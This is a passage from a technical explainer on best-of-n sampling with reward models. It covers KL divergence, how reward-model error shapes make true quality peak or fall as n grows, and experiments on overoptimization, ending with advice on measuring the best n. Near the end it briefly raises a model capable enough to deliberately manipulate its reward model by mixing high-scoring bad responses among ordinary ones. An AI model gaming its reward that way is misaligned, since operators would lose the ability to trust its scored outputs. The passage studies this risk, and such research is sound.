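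The result also does not account for the number of samples. An alternative is to keep drawing until a response scores above a fixed threshold. Beirami and colleagues show that if a share w of responses passes the threshold, this takes 1/w draws on average, has a KL divergence of ln(1/w) and wins 1 − w/2 of the time. Matching the 94.1% win rate of best-of-16 takes 8.5 draws on average instead of 16, but the KL divergence is 2.14 nats instead of 1.84. This method may still be better for an operator who pays for every sample.

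### What KL divergence does not measure

KL divergence measures every change in the output distribution, whether or not it affects quality. Suppose a fine-tuned model starts every response with a phrase that the base model uses once in 1,000 responses, and is otherwise unchanged. Its KL divergence from the base model is ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, more than that of best-of-1,000, although its responses are about as good as before. A harmful change can also have a small KL divergence. If a model gives dangerous advice in 1 of 100 responses instead of 1 of 10,000, and is otherwise unchanged, its KL divergence is only 0.04 nats, about a fifth of the value for best-of-2.

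Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the true reward and to reach the point where it fell. Best-of-n only picks among responses that the base model has written, whereas each step of reinforcement learning changes the model that the previous step produced. A limit of, say, 6 nats found for a model trained with reinforcement learning therefore gives no guidance on n. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the reward-model score. For best-of-n on one base model, n determines the KL divergence and vice versa, apart from ties and repeated responses. KL values measured at different temperatures are not comparable either, because each temperature gives a different starting distribution.

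KL divergence can also miss changes that are obvious to readers. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model by several methods, including two common ones that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. At win rates similar to that of their own method, which imitates best-of-n, these two nearly doubled the average response length, and the estimated KL divergence did not capture the change well. Gui and colleagues also note that a retrained model's KL divergence is hard to estimate from a limited number of samples. For best-of-n, by contrast, the choice of n sets an upper limit on the KL divergence in advance.

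The measure also gives almost no weight to the responses that selection drops, because it averages over those that selection returns. Averaging over the base model's responses instead gives a divergence of n − 1 − ln n, one of several that Mroueh lists, which is 12.2 nats at n = 16 and 58.8 at n = 64. These values are large because selection removes ordinary responses almost completely. At n = 16, a response from the lower half of the scores wins only once in 65,536 prompts. If those responses differ only in style and are not worse, the first measure's 1.84 nats greatly understates the loss of variety.

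Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, because it can return a response only if it was among the n draws. For rare bad responses, this limit is simpler and more useful than any average. If the base model produces a certain kind of bad response once in 10,000 draws, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in 10,000, even if the reward model always gives it the top score. With n = 1,000, it can appear in up to 9.5% of outputs.

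## When a larger n lowers true quality

Independent normal errors make extra samples less valuable but never harmful, so they cannot explain why accuracy sometimes falls at large n. Whether accuracy falls depends on which responses get the highest scores. The quality-by-quantile curve, Q(u), gives the average true reward of the base model's responses at score quantile u. If a reward model ranks every response correctly, Q never falls as u increases. If its scores are unrelated to quality, Q is flat. A reward model can also rank most responses sensibly but give its top scores to bad ones, in which case Q rises for most of the quantile range and drops near u = 1.

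### From the curve to the result of best-of-n

The winner's score quantile has the density n × uⁿ⁻¹, as the KL calculation showed. Multiplying this density by Q(u) and integrating over all quantiles gives the winner's expected true reward:

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du

Khalaf et al. and Gui et al. both build on this identity. At n = 1 the density is 1 everywhere, so V(1) is the base model's average true reward. As n grows, the winner's quantile moves towards 1, and V(n) approaches Q(1).

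Best-of-n selection depends only on the ranking of the scores, so rescaling them in any way that keeps their order changes neither Q nor V(n). A histogram of the scores therefore cannot show whether a larger n lowers true quality.

V(n) also depends mostly on roughly the top 1/n of scores. The winner comes from the top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 8% at n = 8, 47% at n = 64 and 92% at n = 256. Gui and colleagues show that if two quality-by-quantile curves differ only in the top share δ of scores, their values of V(n) differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of the true reward. Suppose two reward models are identical except that one gives its top 0.1% of scores to wrong answers and the other gives them to right answers. Their success rates then differ by at most 1.6 percentage points at n = 16, but by 63 points at n = 1,000.

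A reward model error that affects few answers can still lower quality at a small n if extra samples bring little other benefit. Suppose 30% of answers in the lower half of the reward model's scores are correct, 70% between the 50th and 98th percentiles, and only 20% in the top 2%. The success rate is 49% for a single draw and peaks at 64% at n = 5. At that point the selected answer almost always comes from the upper half, so further samples mainly increase the chance of selecting one from the top 2%. The success rate falls to 56% at n = 16 and to 46% at n = 32, which is lower than for a single draw.

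### One peak or several

V(n) can fall only if Q falls somewhere. The value of the next sample shows why:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

Here dQ(u) is the change in Q at quantile u, and uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the first n draws are all below u and the next one is above it. These probabilities are never negative, so if Q never falls as u increases, V(n) never falls as n increases.

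If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) does the same. Raising n by one multiplies the weight of each change in Q by its quantile u, so the rises, which lie at lower quantiles than the falls, lose weight faster. Once the falls outweigh the rises, they do so at every larger n, and further samples don't help. The best n is therefore the first at which another sample adds nothing. More generally, Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) never has more turning points than Q, though it can have fewer.

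Khalaf and colleagues' stronger claim, that V(n) has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, is too general as stated. Suppose answers are right if their score quantile is between 0.3 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and wrong otherwise. The success rate is 60% at n = 1, 72% at n = 2, 5% at n = 50 and 63% at n = 1,000, so it has a peak and a trough. This does not contradict the theorem by Gui and colleagues, because Q rises, falls and rises again.

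The difference matters when one uses the condition that Khalaf and colleagues give for the best n:

∫₀¹ Q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The left-hand side is the slope of V(n), with n treated as continuous. The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below the quantile e^(−1/n), which is 0.94 at n = 16, and positive above it. At the best n, the contributions to the slope from responses above and below that quantile cancel. The slope is also zero at a trough, so a solution is certain to be the best n only if Q has a single peak.

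A curve averaged over many prompts may have several peaks even if each prompt's curve has only one. Gui and colleagues give the example of a set that mixes easy prompts, whose curves peak at low quantiles, with hard prompts, whose curves peak at high ones. The average curve still determines V(n), but the n at which V(n) first stops rising may not be the best.

### Four shapes of error

Whether Q falls at the highest scores depends on what produces those scores. Suppose again that the score is the true reward plus an independent error, but that the true reward has a limited range, as when answers are either right (1) or wrong (0). A score of 6 then requires an error of 5 if the answer is right and 6 if it is wrong. The result depends on how much rarer the larger error is.

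With normal errors, each further unit of error is rarer than the last by a growing factor. An error of 2 is 12 times as likely as an error of 3 if the standard deviation is 1, and an error of 5 is 245 times as likely as an error of 6. The higher the score, the more certain it is that the answer is right. If p is the share of right answers and σ the standard deviation of the error, then

odds that an answer with score s is right = p/(1 − p) × e^((2s − 1)/(2σ²))

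Q therefore approaches the highest possible true reward, and V(n) keeps rising, though the remaining distance from the maximum shrinks more slowly than any negative power of n.

Laplace errors become rarer by the same factor with each additional unit of size, so above a score of 1, a higher score is no more evidence that the answer is right. The odds that it is right stay at p/(1 − p) × e^(1/b), where b is the scale of the error. V(n) therefore levels off quickly, and further samples are mostly wasted.

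Heavy-tailed errors, such as those from Student's t or Pareto distributions, become rarer so slowly that an error of 21 is almost as likely as one of 20. An extreme score is therefore almost no evidence of whether the answer is right. For a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, where a lower ν means heavier tails, an error of s − 1 is about (s/(s − 1))^(ν + 1) times as likely as an error of s. This ratio approaches 1 as s grows, so Q returns to the base model's average as n increases. If some n does better than a single draw, there must be a best n, after which the gain gradually disappears.

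In the fourth case, the errors are normal but vary more on bad responses than on good ones. Most extreme scores then belong to bad responses, because only their errors are often large enough. The reason is visible in the logarithm of the normal density for a response with true reward r and error spread σ:

−s²/(2σ²) + s × r/σ² + terms that do not grow with s

The spread affects both terms, but the true reward r appears only in the second. The first term grows with s² and the second in proportion to s, so the first dominates at extreme scores, and Q approaches the true reward of the responses with the largest spread. If those are the worst responses, V(n) falls below the base average as n grows.

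The table gives the share of answers that are right at each of three scores, when half of all answers are right. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 in the first three rows, and in the last row 1 on right answers and 1.4 on wrong ones.

| Error | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 6 | Limit for extreme scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 82% | 97% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Laplace | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
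| Student's t, ν = 3 | 86% | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| Normal, larger on wrong answers | 70% | 48% | 5% | 0% |

At a score of 2, the heavy-tailed reward model looks like the best of the four.

Gui and colleagues cover the first three cases with one formula that holds for any bounded true reward R. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls at very large errors. Then the limit of Q is

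E[R × e^(λR)] / E[e^(λR)]

where E stands for the average over the base model's responses. For normal errors λ is infinite and the limit is the highest true reward. For Laplace errors λ is 1/b. For heavy tails λ is 0, which leaves the plain average of R. They also prove a converse to the result that log-concave errors never cause a fall. For every error distribution that is not log-concave, there is some true reward with two possible values for which Q falls somewhere.

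In their simulations, the true reward was uniformly distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and n went up to 512. With t-distributed errors and ν = 2.5, V(n) peaked at n = 12 when scores and true rewards had a correlation of 0.5, and at n = 32 when the correlation was 0.95. From the peak to n = 512, V(n) fell by 0.50 standard deviations in the first case and 0.30 in the second. A more accurate reward model with the same ν thus delayed and reduced the downturn but did not remove it. With ν = 30, V(n) should also eventually fall in theory, but no downturn appeared by n = 512.

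Errors that were larger on bad responses lowered true quality more. At a correlation of 0.5, V(n) peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 1.94 standard deviations by n = 512. No response can be more than 1.73 standard deviations above the average, so a fall that large made best-of-512 worse than a single random draw. When the errors were larger on good responses, V(n) was still rising at n = 512.

Real reward models need not fit any one of these cases. Most errors could be normally distributed while a few responses, perhaps in an unusual format, get wildly wrong scores. Gui and colleagues prove that a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors brings V(n) back to the base average as n grows. If one response in 10,000 has such an error, these errors can affect at most 0.6% of selections at n = 64, which few experiments would detect, but up to 63% at n = 10,000. A curve that rises up to the largest n tested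 therefore doesn't show whether quality keeps rising at larger n.

### Right and wrong answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between right and wrong answers. If a share p of the base model's answers is right, n draws contain about np right answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest score among the right answers beats the highest score among the wrong ones.

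Best-of-2 is better than a single draw if and only if a random right answer usually outscores a random wrong one. When n is very large, the effect of raising it depends on whether right or wrong answers get the highest scores.

| Does a right answer usually outscore a wrong one? | Group with the highest scores at very large n | Typical effect of raising n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Right answers | Steady improvement |
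| Yes | Wrong answers | Improvement, then decline |
| No | Right answers | Decline, then improvement |
| No | Wrong answers | Steady decline |

Khalaf and colleagues list the same four patterns. If the scores of right answers and wrong answers are each normally distributed, selection favors the group with the higher mean when n is small. As n grows, it eventually favors the group with the larger standard deviation, or the higher mean if the standard deviations are equal. Quality therefore rises and then falls only if right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the larger standard deviation. Yano and colleagues found this combination in most of the real score distributions they examined.

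The highest of n scores with mean μ and spread σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Right answers start with a fixed lead, the difference between the means, while the advantage of the larger spread keeps growing with n. Setting the two highest scores equal gives the crossover

n* = exp( (difference of means)² / (2 × (difference of spreads)²) )

When the means differ by 1, n* is about 23 if the spreads differ by 0.4 and about 260 if they differ by 0.3.

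The best n is smaller than these values, because the success rate has already begun to decline by the time the wrong answers catch up at n*. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a crossover and not as the exact optimum, but they also report that it agreed well with the best n in their simulations. Computing V(n) directly for these two cases does not confirm that agreement. The table gives the success rate when half of all answers are right, the means differ by 1, and the right answers have a spread of 1.

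| n | Spread of wrong answers 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 74% | 68% | 66% |
| 8 | 81% | 71% | 67% |
| 16 | 86% | 71% | 66% |
| 64 | 92% | 69% | 59% |
| 256 | 95% | 64% | 49% |

With a spread of 1.4, the success rate peaks near n = 7, not 23. With a spread of 1.3, it peaks near n = 15, and an operator who used n* = 260 would generate 17 times as many samples and get 64% right instead of 71%. But the curve is flat near the peak, so using half or twice the best n lowers the success rate by about one percentage point or less.

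The formula is also very sensitive to the spreads. A difference of 0.5 gives n* = 7, and a difference of 0.2 gives about 270,000. If the two spreads are estimated as 1.0 and 1.4 from 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the difference has a standard error of about 0.17, and a range of one standard error either way runs from n* = 5 to more than 10,000. The formula also leaves out p, although wrong answers have more chances to get the top score when they are more common. A more useful part of the result is the warning sign, a larger spread of scores among wrong answers than among right ones.

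In the column with equal spreads, the success rate keeps rising with n, but slowly. At n = 256, 5% of selections still fail, whereas a perfect reward model would fail on fewer than one in 65,000 prompts at n = 16.

### What pairwise accuracy cannot reveal

For right and wrong answers, let A be the share of right–wrong pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. This pairwise accuracy determines the gain from the second sample exactly:

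V(2) − V(1) = p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

A does not determine the gain from any sample after the second. In the case with a spread of 1 for right answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, A is 72% and best-of-2 succeeds 61% of the time. Swapping the spreads changes neither figure, but it raises the success rate at n = 64 from 59% to 99%.

Pairwise accuracy misses this because it gives every pair the same weight. Only about 2% of random pairs include a response from the top 1% of scores, so ranking all of those pairs wrongly would lower accuracy by at most about two percentage points. The reward model in the earlier example, with its faulty top 2%, has a pairwise accuracy of 68%. If 70% of the answers in that top 2% were right, as in the rest of the upper half, its accuracy would rise only to 70%, but the success rate at n = 64 would rise from 34% to 70%.

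Low accuracy is still a useful warning. If accuracy is below 50%, even a second sample does harm, and Gui and colleagues found that real reward models that were faulty at the top of their score range also tended to have low accuracy. But high accuracy over all pairs does not make a large n safe.

### When good responses are rare

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what any selection method can guarantee if one knows only the reward model's average error. They measure this error as ε², the average squared difference between the reward-model score and the true reward over the base model's responses. The second quantity in their analysis is coverage, which describes how often the base model already writes the responses one wants. For a target distribution of good responses, the coverage coefficient is

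C = the average, over the target's responses, of (probability under the target / probability under the base model)

If the target consists of the best 1% of the base model's responses, C is 100. A high coefficient therefore means poor coverage.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for C of at least 16, no selection method can guarantee to come closer to the target's average true reward than

¼ × √C × ε

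The square root arises because a reward model can make all its errors on the 1% of responses that matter. Errors of 10ε on those responses and none on the rest give an average squared error of 0.01 × 100ε² = ε². With true rewards from 0 to 1, ε = 0.05 and C = 100, the bound is 0.125. More samples cannot remove this shortfall, because it comes from missing information about the true reward.

Best-of-n can match the best possible guarantee if n is chosen well and coverage is uniform, meaning that no response is more than a fixed number of times as likely under the target as under the base model. It falls short if only the average of this likelihood ratio is limited, as in the coefficient C. In either case, its performance can deteriorate once n passes a threshold. Good responses that are rare under the base model remain rare when n is small. A large n makes them more likely to be selected,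 but it also favours rare bad responses whose scores are far too high.

These results concern the worst reward model with a given average error, and a particular reward model may do much better. The squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score can greatly increase ε without changing which response is selected. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may therefore be conservative. The theorem by Gui and colleagues applies to a given reward model and base model and can identify the best n for them, but only if one knows Q.

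## Where true quality peaked in experiments

Finding the peak of V(n) takes hundreds or thousands of responses per prompt and a true reward for each. That is too many responses for people to label, so researchers use a large reward model in place of the true reward or choose problems with checkable answers. The best n in their experiments ranges from 1 to at least 256, the largest value some of them tried.

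### A large reward model in the part of the human

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement in 2022. Their base model had 1.2 billion parameters and had been fine-tuned on human-written responses to a broad mix of instructions. A 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained earlier on human preferences, supplied the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of the base model's responses, always marking the one with the higher true reward as better, so the labels contained no noise. They then trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and used each one for best-of-n.

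They set the base model's average true reward to 0 and plotted the gain against d, the square root of the KL divergence. One formula fitted the curves of all their reward models:

true gain = d × (a − b × d)

The constant a sets how steeply the true reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the curve bends down. With b = 0, the formula would nearly match the normal-error model, in which the true gain for n between 2 and 64 is about 1.3 × ρ × d. Gao and colleagues attribute most of b to the reward model selecting responses unlike its training data more often as n grows.

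A formula with two free constants can fit almost any hump, so predicting new results is better evidence for it than fitting existing ones. The formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results of later best-of-n runs up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, well. No formula was found that described the reward-model score equally well.

### From the fitted curve to a value of n

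The slope of the curve is a − 2 × b × d, which is zero at

d = a/(2b)

The KL divergence at the peak is therefore a²/(4b²), and the true gain there is a²/(4b). This is half of what the initial slope a would have given at the same distance. (A figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum true reward, but that is the distance at which the maximum lies.)

The distance converts to n through KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, whose solution is close to e^(1 + KL) except at very small n. If a/b = 4, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL of 4 nats and n = 147. The ratios in the table are illustrative, not fitted.

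| a/b | KL at the peak (nats) | n at the peak | Smallest n with 90% of the peak gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 25 | 7 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 147 | 17 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 1,407 | 50 |
| 6 | 9.00 | 22,025 | 182 |

The best n grows exponentially with the square of a/b, so a modest improvement in the reward model can change it greatly. If b halves while a stays the same, the peak gain doubles, but the best n can rise from 25 to 22,025.

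The last column matters more for someone paying for samples. At a/b = 4, the gain peaks at best-of-147, but best-of-17 gets 90% of it. Past the peak, the gain doesn't fall back to 90% until n reaches about 2,800, and the winner stays better than a single draw until n is around 24 million. By this formula, an operator who misses the best n by a factor of five in either direction loses little true reward, though overshooting uses far more compute.

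### Reward-model size, data and base-model size

As the reward model grew, b fell smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. With larger reward models, the true reward peaked higher and farther from the base model. Gao and colleagues left out two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, whose accuracy was close to chance.

More training data also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization, but a and b changed less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing, and repeating the same data barely helped. On the usual training loss, a model that guesses scores 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 comparisons brought it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues expected larger reward models to pass the threshold with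 fewer comparisons, but found no such effect. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and they acknowledge that it may be an artifact of their setup.

They also guessed that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to selection, whatever their sizes and amounts of data. The true reward at n = 1,000 weakly supported this. If this holds, a team choosing between a larger reward model and more labels can compare the two options' held-out losses before running any best-of-n experiment.

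A base model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher true reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and therefore at almost the same n. The gap between the reward-model score and the true reward was also nearly the same. This suggests that the best n measured on a small model may be a reasonable first guess for a larger one from the same family, although the comparison covers only two sizes.

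### How the peak depends on the number of comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues studied the dependence on data with a similar design and newer models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3 to provide the true reward. For training data, they used responses from the base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct at temperature 1, to 1,000 user prompts from a public chat site. Each prompt contributed 300 pairs, so the smallest training set of 600 comparisons came from two prompts and the largest, of 300,000, from all 1,000. For the test, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts and computed the true gain for n up to 8,192.

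Their theoretical result adds a limit on the KL divergence to the limit from the training data, described earlier. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain can grow no faster than

√(min(ln M, K))

apart from constants. While K is the smaller of the two, the gain grows with √K, which is the same as d, so this part agrees with the early rise that Gao and colleagues measured. Once K exceeds about ln M, the data limit takes over.

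To test the predicted dependence on M, the number of comparisons, Aouad and colleagues measured how each reward model's highest average true gain over all values of n grew with M. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in ln M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and marginally better with noisy labels. For the two larger reward models with noise-free labels, √(ln M) fit significantly better than ln M. √(ln M) rises by only 0.41 as M goes from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, and by 0.36 from 10,000 to 100,000.

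The fit is good from 600 comparisons upward, so a threshold at 2,000 like the one in the 2022 experiments is unlikely here. That threshold may have come from those reward models and their training.

Two details make the measured peaks slightly uncertain. Aouad and colleagues picked the best n on the same 128 prompts they used to measure its gain, so the winner's curse makes the reported gain slightly too high. The theory also assumes normally distributed true rewards, but on the four prompts they inspected, the distributions had a longer tail on the bad side, so excellent responses were rarer than a normal distribution would predict.

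#### What the theory implies past the peak

The limit on the gain levels off when K passes ln M, but it doesn't fall. In the proofs, the reward model scores each response by its expected true reward given all the comparisons. The average score of the selected responses then equals their average true reward, so a larger n can waste samples but can't lower the expected true reward. Trained reward models don't have this guarantee. A fall past the peak therefore shows that a reward model's highest scores contain errors that its training data alone didn't make unavoidable.

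#### A rough rule for n

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL divergence that grows with ln M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Their upper limit on the gain stops growing at a KL divergence of about ln M, and the gain they prove reachable stops growing at about half that. Because the KL divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1, the usable n should grow at a rate between √M and M. If true quality peaks at n = 32 with a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons, it might peak between n = 64 and n = 128 with one trained on 40,000 similar comparisons.

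This is inferred from the bounds rather than measured, since the fits concern the height of the peak and not its position. It also gives only a ratio. The absolute value depends on p, the share of the compared responses that are relevant to a given prompt, so it may be quite different with one comparison on each of 10,000 prompts than with 300 comparisons on each of 33 prompts.

### Noisy labels

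Khalaf and colleagues used much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters. They trained them on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, either without label noise or with a random 25% of the labels wrong, and used four random seeds for each setup. The base model had 1.4 billion parameters, and a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true reward. The test used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each.

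In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell as n increased, even with noise-free labels. The fall was more pronounced when the labels were noisy or the reward model was trained on less data. In other runs, the true reward fell from the second sample onwards, so the best n was 1. In a few runs, it stayed flat or fell over small and medium n, then rose suddenly at large n. An operator who had tested only up to medium n would have given up on these reward models too early.

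The immediate falls don't fit well with the rule that more data allows a larger n. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a large training set may expose a reward model's errors early, so that the true reward declines at once, while a small training set may produce a deceptive gain at small n. They did not test this explanation.

You can compare your own labels with the 25% noise by measuring how often two annotators disagree. If each annotator independently mislabels 25% of pairs, they disagree on 37.5%. The legal dataset described earlier had about 80% agreement, which by the same calculation corresponds to wrong labels on about 11% of pairs. That would put it between the noise-free and noisy runs.

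Random noise may also be too simple a model, because people disagree most about pairs of similar quality. Aouad and colleagues simulated this with the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes a wrong label more likely when the true rewards are close. These errors do less damage because the two options are almost equally good. The simulation reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, but the peak gain still grew with √(ln M), though the fit was slightly looser.

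### Problems with checkable answers

When a program can check answers, researchers don't need a stand-in for true quality and can test reward models that others trained on real preferences. Yu and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at temperature 1 and a small public reward model from the OpenAssistant project (OASST). They raised n in powers of two up to 512 on GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks).

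| Problem set | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 | Share of the peak accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 10% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 26% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 90% |

On BigBench-Hard, the reward model ended up choosing a wrong answer almost every time. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how different these problems are from the reward model's training data. On unfamiliar problems, the reward model relies on surface features that usually go with good answers, such as length and step-by-step layout. In one of their GSM8K examples, the top-scored response out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and in another, a short, correct response ranked 976th.

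The task alone does not determine whether true quality peaks in a given range of n. Two newer public reward models, also small, showed the same rise and fall on GSM8K. But Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and MATH-500, scored them with four reward models, and found no statistically supported fall on either set when the reward model saw both question and answer.

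The results may differ partly because the studies defined a fall differently. Gui and colleagues counted a fall only if the whole 95% interval for the drop from the peak to the largest n was above zero, after correcting for having used the data to pick the peak. They also tested n only up to 256. Yu and colleagues note that many GSM8K responses contain the right result but not in the required format, so part of the fall they measured could come from the reward model preferring badly formatted answers rather than wrong ones.

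#### A fall caused by the input format

The clearest fall in accuracy that Gui and colleagues found on mathematics came when they removed the question from the reward model's input. They used a fixed set of 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and a reward model called Tulu. With the question and the answer as input, accuracy peaked at n = 64. With the answer alone, it peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6.0 percentage points by n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). Answers in the top 1% of scores were right 5.4 points more often than average when the input included the question and 3.1 points less often when it didn't.

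When Gui and colleagues hid the question but kept its place in the conversation, accuracy peaked at n = 96, and the later drop of 0.8 points was within the margin of error. The missing information was therefore not enough to explain the reward model's failure. The model seems to have failed because the input did not look like the conversations it was trained on. Before concluding that a reward model is unsafe at large n, it is worth checking that its input exactly matches its training format.

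#### Falls on code

Gui and colleagues also used a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four base models on five tasks, including mathematics, science questions and code. Pairing the tasks with the available reward models gave 65 combinations. In only a few of these, all on code, the reward model gave its top scores to worse-than-average answers.

These results are reassuring for using n = 8 or 16 on similar tasks with a good public reward model. They are much weaker evidence about larger n, because a fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores would almost never appear among 32 responses.

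### Why the peaks lie so far apart

| Experiment | True reward from | Base model | Reward models | Largest n or pool | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | 6-billion-parameter reward model | 1.2 or 6 billion parameters | 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained for the experiment | 60,000 | Rise, then fall |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70-billion-parameter reward model | 4 billion parameters | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained for the experiment | 8,192 | Peak gain grows with √(ln M) |
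| Khalaf and colleagues | Reward model trained on human preferences | 1.4 billion parameters | 44 million parameters, trained for the experiment | 12,600 | Rise then fall, immediate fall, or late rise |
| Yu and colleagues | Correctness check | 3 billion parameters | Small public models | 512 | Rise, then fall |
| Gui and colleagues, mathematics | Correctness check | 7 billion parameters | Four existing models | 256 | No supported fall with question and answer as input |
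| Gui and colleagues, public collection | Correctness check | Four models | 65 combinations with tasks | 32 | Bad top scores rare, all on code |

Much of the spread in the peaks comes from measuring them in n. In the formula of Gao and colleagues, raising a/b from 3 to 5 moves the peak in true quality from n = 25 to n = 1,407, but the distance d at the peak grows by less than a factor of two. The crossover formula of Yano and colleagues has the same exponential form. Measured peaks are therefore best compared on a logarithmic scale, where the difference between 64 and 128 is small.

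The experiments also differ in whether the reward model was trained on the base model's responses. In the first three, the reward models learned from comparisons between those responses. Most users of a public reward model lack this advantage, and the experiments of Razin and colleagues, described earlier, showed how much accuracy a reward model can lose without it. A peak n measured with specially trained reward models is therefore probably too high for someone using a public one, unless that model is much better in other ways. The four reward models that Gui and colleagues used on mathematics were evidently good enough up to n = 256.

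The mix of easy and hard prompts also shifts the peak of an average curve, so the best n for one set of prompts may not be the best for another, even with the same two models.

Some researchers found no peak because of the range of n they tested. Most of the real score distributions that Yano and colleagues examined had the pattern that leads to an eventual fall, whereas Gui and colleagues found few bad reward models among their 65 combinations. Both findings can be true, because Gui and colleagues had only 32 responses per prompt and the crossover can easily lie at thousands of samples.

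The rule of thumb quoted in the first section, that accuracy stalls or drops beyond roughly 64 to 256 samples, fits some of these results. That range would have been far too high for the runs where quality fell from the start and for the reward model that saw only the answers. Without measurements, an n between 4 and 16 is a safer start. By the formula of Gao and colleagues, it already captures most of the gain unless the peak lies well beyond n = 100, and few of the faults described here had done much harm at those values.

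### What a stand-in for people can show

A stand-in for true quality makes it possible to measure the whole curve. Khalaf and colleagues had true rewards for about 10 million responses, and Aouad and colleagues had them for more than 1 million. That is enough to estimate the average true reward precisely even at an n of several thousand. Researchers can also change one factor, such as the number of comparisons, while keeping everything else fixed. The results on how the peak moves with data, noise and model size depend on this control.

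Experiments that use a stand-in for human judgment measure the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiments is that they leave out a second gap, between the labels and what people want. They give the example of a labeller who picks a response that only appears to do what was asked. In a real system, selection exploits both gaps.

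The measured peaks probably come at too large an n, because the experiments use a stand-in for human judges both to label the training data and to measure quality. Reward models trained on the stand-in's labels also learn its faults, and the measurement misses the faults they share. Measured quality can therefore keep rising where people would already see a decline. Gao and colleagues mention this kind of correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human labels. Two of the later experiments added random noise to the labels, but this does not solve the problem, because random errors tend to average out over many comparisons and a shared preference does not.

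A correctness check is not affected by such a preference, so the drops in correctness on mathematics and code are stronger evidence that real reward models can fail at large n. None of these experiments had people judge the selected responses at each n, which would be the direct test of quality for letters, summaries or advice.

The base models the researchers ran themselves were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating their formula to models that, unlike theirs, are capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose. Such a model could mix high-scoring bad responses in with its ordinary ones, and the n at which true quality peaks would then depend on how often it did so.

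## Measuring the curve and choosing n

In the published experiments, the n that gave the highest true quality ranged from 1 to more than 256, so operators have to measure the best n for their own models and prompts. One stored pool of candidates is enough for this, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, and the same pool gives the result for every n up to its size.

### Building the pool

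The pool holds K responses to each of P prompts. The prompts should be a random sample of those the system will receive, and the base model should run at the temperature it will use in deployment. The reward model scores every response in exactly the format it was trained on.

The number of answers per problem, K, limits the largest n one can study, while the number of problems, P, mostly determines the precision. For their mathematics experiment, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 problems, or 128,000 in all. The same total would cover 4,000 problems with 32 answers each, which would cut the standard error to about a third but make it impossible to measure the curve above n = 32. K should be a few times larger than any n under consideration, because one can only recognize a peak by also seeing the curve fall after it.

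If the success rate on P prompts is p, its standard error is at most √(p(1 − p)/P). For a 70% success rate and 500 prompts, this bound is about 0.02, so a 95% interval extends about 4 percentage points either way. Halving the bound takes 2,000 prompts. More responses per prompt can lower the error somewhat, but the error from differences in difficulty between prompts remains.

### Getting true rewards for enough of it

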